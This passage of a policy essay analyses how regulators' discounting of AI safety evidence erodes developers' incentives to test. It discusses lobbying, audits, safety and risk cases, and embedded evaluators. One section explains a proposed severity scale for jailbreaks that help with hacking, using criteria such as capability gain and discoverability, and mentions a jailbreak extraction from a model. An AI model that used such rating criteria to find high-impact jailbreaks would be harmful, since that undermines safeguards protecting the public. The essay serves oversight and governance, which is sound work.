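An official who misjudges one finding, or that official's successor, will usually have to rule on the same developer's next system. By then developers, outside researchers and the government's own testers will have seen how much weight the official gave the last finding, and some of them will have changed what they do. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI, where regulators have made few repeated decisions, so the argument is based mostly on incentives.

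### When a careful test pays

A developer has to run some tests just to make its product work. As far as the regulator is concerned, more careful testing is worth paying for when

(rise in the chance of approval from a good result) × (value of approval) > cost of testing

Suppose approval is worth $200 million to a developer and careful testing costs $10 million. If a good test result raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, the result is worth $40 million and the developer should test. If officials discount the result so that it adds only 3 points, it is worth $6 million and the developer saves money by not testing. The developer breaks even when a good result adds 5 points.

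This leaves out the risk of a bad result. Suppose safe models pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe models 30%, and the regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Assume also that the developer must publish the result, and that the chance of approval equals the regulator's estimate that the model is safe. A pass raises that estimate from 50% to 75%, and a failure lowers it to 12.5%. On average, testing raises a safe model's chance of approval by about 19 percentage points, worth $37.5 million to its developer, and lowers an unsafe model's chance by the same amount. A developer that knows whether its model is safe therefore wants the test only if it is safe, which helps the regulator tell safe models from unsafe ones.

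At half weight, the safe developer's average gain falls to about 10 points, which still covers the cost of the test. At a quarter weight, it falls to just below 5 points, which no longer does. Careful testing may therefore change very little under mild discounting, then end quite suddenly as the discounting gets heavier.

Ignoring warnings has a similar effect. If officials approve 95% of systems regardless of warnings, even a perfect test result can raise a system's chance of approval by only 5 percentage points, which is worth exactly what the test costs.

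At the next decision, the regulator gets a cheap test instead of a careful one. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so officials rightly give it little weight, which again lowers the reward for careful testing. After a round or two, officials are no longer discounting the evidence, because it really is poor. The later decision would pass the four checks, even though an earlier decision helped cause the problem.

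### Lobbying, silence and lost expertise

Developers can also spend the money on persuasion. If $10 million of lobbying raises the chance of approval by 6 percentage points, it returns $12 million. That makes it a worse investment than a test worth $40 million but a better one than a test worth $6 million.

In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, complained to the government about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), calls this a clear conflict of interest. Anthropic does a lot of both lobbying and testing, so the case is not evidence that it lobbies instead of testing. The Fable settlement is a more worrying example for other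 developers because its published terms named no test result. The engineers Anthropic sent to Washington may well have brought good evidence, but a rival company can't see that.

Outside researchers spend their own time and take on legal risk, often with no reward except seeing someone act on their findings. Suppose 20 of them each have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 88%. If 15 give up after officials ignore their reports, that chance falls to 41%. The regulator then receives fewer reports and may conclude that the product has improved. The lack of protests against Waymo's 2025 expansion could likewise mean that people had given up objecting, not that they had no objections.

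Overreaction could also discourage reporting. A researcher who wants a flaw repaired may hesitate to report it if the government might respond with an order that takes the model offline worldwide, as it did after Amazon's warning.

Government testers have less reason to stay when their reports change nothing, and those who leave are hard to replace because companies compete for the same specialists. Matthew Johnson's resignation from the Pentagon is a single case and proves little. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee credits the work of Britain's AISI partly to its access to talent, and warns that government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. A testing body that loses those skills produces weaker findings, and later officials will have good reason to trust them less.

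An unexplained decision also makes a bad precedent. Suppose a regulator approves a medical chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 500 conversations, and publishes no reasons. A rival with the same error rate then applies and asks for equal treatment. A better test would be worth paying for if the regulator had doubted the figure, but a waste of money if it had accepted the risk, and the rival can't tell which it did. Treating like cases alike normally protects against discounting, but here it would repeat the original mistake.

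### Whether companies would test anyway

Developers have reasons to test that don't depend on a regulator. A harmful product can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In the example above, officials reduced the test's value to $6 million, so these other reasons need to add only $4 million to make it worth running. If careful testing removes a 2% chance of a $300 million legal bill, it saves the developer another $6 million on average, which is enough to justify the test.

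Liability is a weaker check if the developer can pass it on. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers in Britain have "far too much freedom" to shift liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to identify the risks. If contracts moved half of that legal bill to customers, the test would save the developer only $3 million, which is again less than it would cost.

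Concern for its reputation didn't make S.E. Massengill test its medicine for toxicity in 1937. That is one old case, and newer evidence supports the objection that reputation leads companies to test, since Anthropic let in outside evaluators before any law required it. But *Certified Safe* lists intense competition among the reasons developers skimp on safety, and a test that delays a launch costs a developer much more than the testers' fees.

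Disclosure laws cover only results that exist, so a developer that fears a bad result can avoid publishing it by not running the test. Disclosure laws alone may therefore reduce testing by the companies that most need it.

The objection is right that discounting seldom stops testing altogether, but it is less convincing for tests that look for the risk of rare disasters that would mostly harm strangers. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the harm, and its customers may never ask about a danger they don't face. The regulator's approval may therefore be most of the company's reward for running such tests.

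### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After Fable returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
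|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort a working attack takes once the attacker knows the technique | A lot | Very little |
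| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. A zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer may raise the provisional level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

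A shared scale for scoring jailbreaks mainly helps with unexplained precedents, because the next developer can see how officials rated the last jailbreak. It might also encourage researchers, who would know what counts as serious. However, a technique scores lower if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential than if it is posted online. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if officials acted only on high scores, researchers would get more attention by publishing.

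The draft would also have favoured its author in June. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce what Amazon had extracted from Fable, so the capability gain would probably have been zero and the rating CJS-0. Officials were worried about what someone might extract next, but the scale rates techniques that somebody has already found. Officials could also discount a warning by scoring its capability gain at zero or, if they distrusted the developer, raise a low score by claiming that the criteria underestimate the risk. No law commits any government to a particular response at any level, so officials could accept a score of CJS-4 without acting on it.

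### Thresholds fixed in advance

If a regulator says in advance which result will earn approval, the developer knows what a good test is worth. In the example, a pass that raises the chance of approval from 10% to 90% is worth $160 million, 16 times the cost of the test. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator set specific requirements while a model is still in training and that the developer plan an experiment to meet each one. This restores the incentive to test and makes lobbying after the result less useful, though lobbying over the requirements may increase.

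Thresholds work best for things that people can measure. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aviation standard that requires a navigation system to locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a stated reliability. AI thresholds are often vaguer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The two organisations disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold even though both had seen extensive private data.

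A regulator can exploit a vague threshold by declaring that it hasn't been crossed. It can also admit that the threshold was crossed but say it was too cautious, which may be true, as METR's low estimate of the risk suggests.

Clymer and colleagues want the acceptable probability of a harm to fall as its severity rises, as in aviation, where officials use a grid of five likelihoods and five severities. The principle is sound, but it gives officials another way to discount safety evidence. An official who reclassifies a possible harm from "catastrophic" to "major" can accept a higher probability of it without disputing any test results.

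### Safety cases and risk cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues note that six British industries already use safety cases. They divide the arguments a developer can make about an AI system into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system behaves reliably even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Anthropic's case for Fable relied on classifiers, so it was a control argument.

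A developer writing its own safety case may leave out a danger, and the regulator may not notice. Clymer and colleagues cite the engineer Nancy Leveson, who described this weakness, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who found a similar one when he investigated the crash of an RAF Nimrod. They therefore propose that regulators also read a *risk case*, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The two sides would answer each other over several rounds, partly in person. The regulator would fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

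Funding outside researchers to make the case for risk, and requiring someone to answer them, is the best remedy for their silence. It would also maintain expertise outside the companies. A regulator could still underfund the risk case and then call it thin. It could also treat the two sides as advocates who cancel out and settle halfway between them, which looks fair but discounts the stronger case when one side has much better evidence.

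Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors keep checking a safety case after approval, and that the regulator revoke the certificate at once if new evidence invalidates it. These checks would give researchers a reason to report flaws in systems already on sale. The FDA's record suggests that officials act slowly once a product is on sale.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

The governor of Illinois signed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first such state law in the US, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A compulsory audit prevents the incentive problem differently from a threshold, because the developer has to pay for the audit whether or not a good result would help the developer. Annual audits should also give auditors steady work and a reason to train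 staff.

A yearly audit may be out of date by the time officials read it. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. An official could reasonably argue that an audit of one version reveals little about a later one, but could just as easily use this argument as an excuse to ignore a fault that every version shares.

Evaluators who work inside the company can keep up better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise and to own no shares in the company they assess. The six METR staff can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes'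 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that it had made redactions at Anthropic's request and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

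Four days later METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had the right to review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version. METR referred readers to the redacted assessment for its broader understanding, which drew on much more internal information. A regulator should probably prefer the redacted report as well, because officials can see where material was removed and ask for it, but they can't see where a summary was tactfully edited.

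Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The point about authority is the strongest, because METR depends on Anthropic for access, while a bank examiner gets its power from the state. But Gyges wrote in September, and two months later METR disclosed how much Anthropic had cut and publicly questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would be unlikely to do either.

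Embedding outside specialists in AI labs mostly counters the loss of expertise, since it keeps them close to the newest models. Burnham endorsed the idea on 30 November. According to the transcript that Byrne published, he told MPs that independent experts should check developers' work, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". A regulator could still dismiss an embedded evaluator's warning because the evidence is missing or the evaluator has friends at the company. Those are fair reasons for some caution, but an official who can demand the unredacted report has no good reason not to do so.

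### The Commons committee's proposals

In Britain, no body approves advanced models before release, so a good test result can't raise the chance of approval, and the reward in the formula is zero. *Guardrails for growth*, by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps, including the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of a power to stop deployment. If Parliament filled both of these gaps, developers would have something to gain from careful tests.

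The other gaps the committee lists correspond to the other effects of discounting. Definitions of acceptable harm would make precedents easier to follow. Whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports would continue to provide information after outside researchers have given up, and stronger liability would give developers a reason to test even if officials ignored the results. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and it warns that no single approach is enough.

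These measures would give ministers more information and more power to act on it, but wouldn't by themselves make ministers weigh a finding properly. The committee observes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. A legal power to act doesn't guarantee it either. Unless Parliament also required a written answer, a minister could side with the company against AISI without giving a reason.
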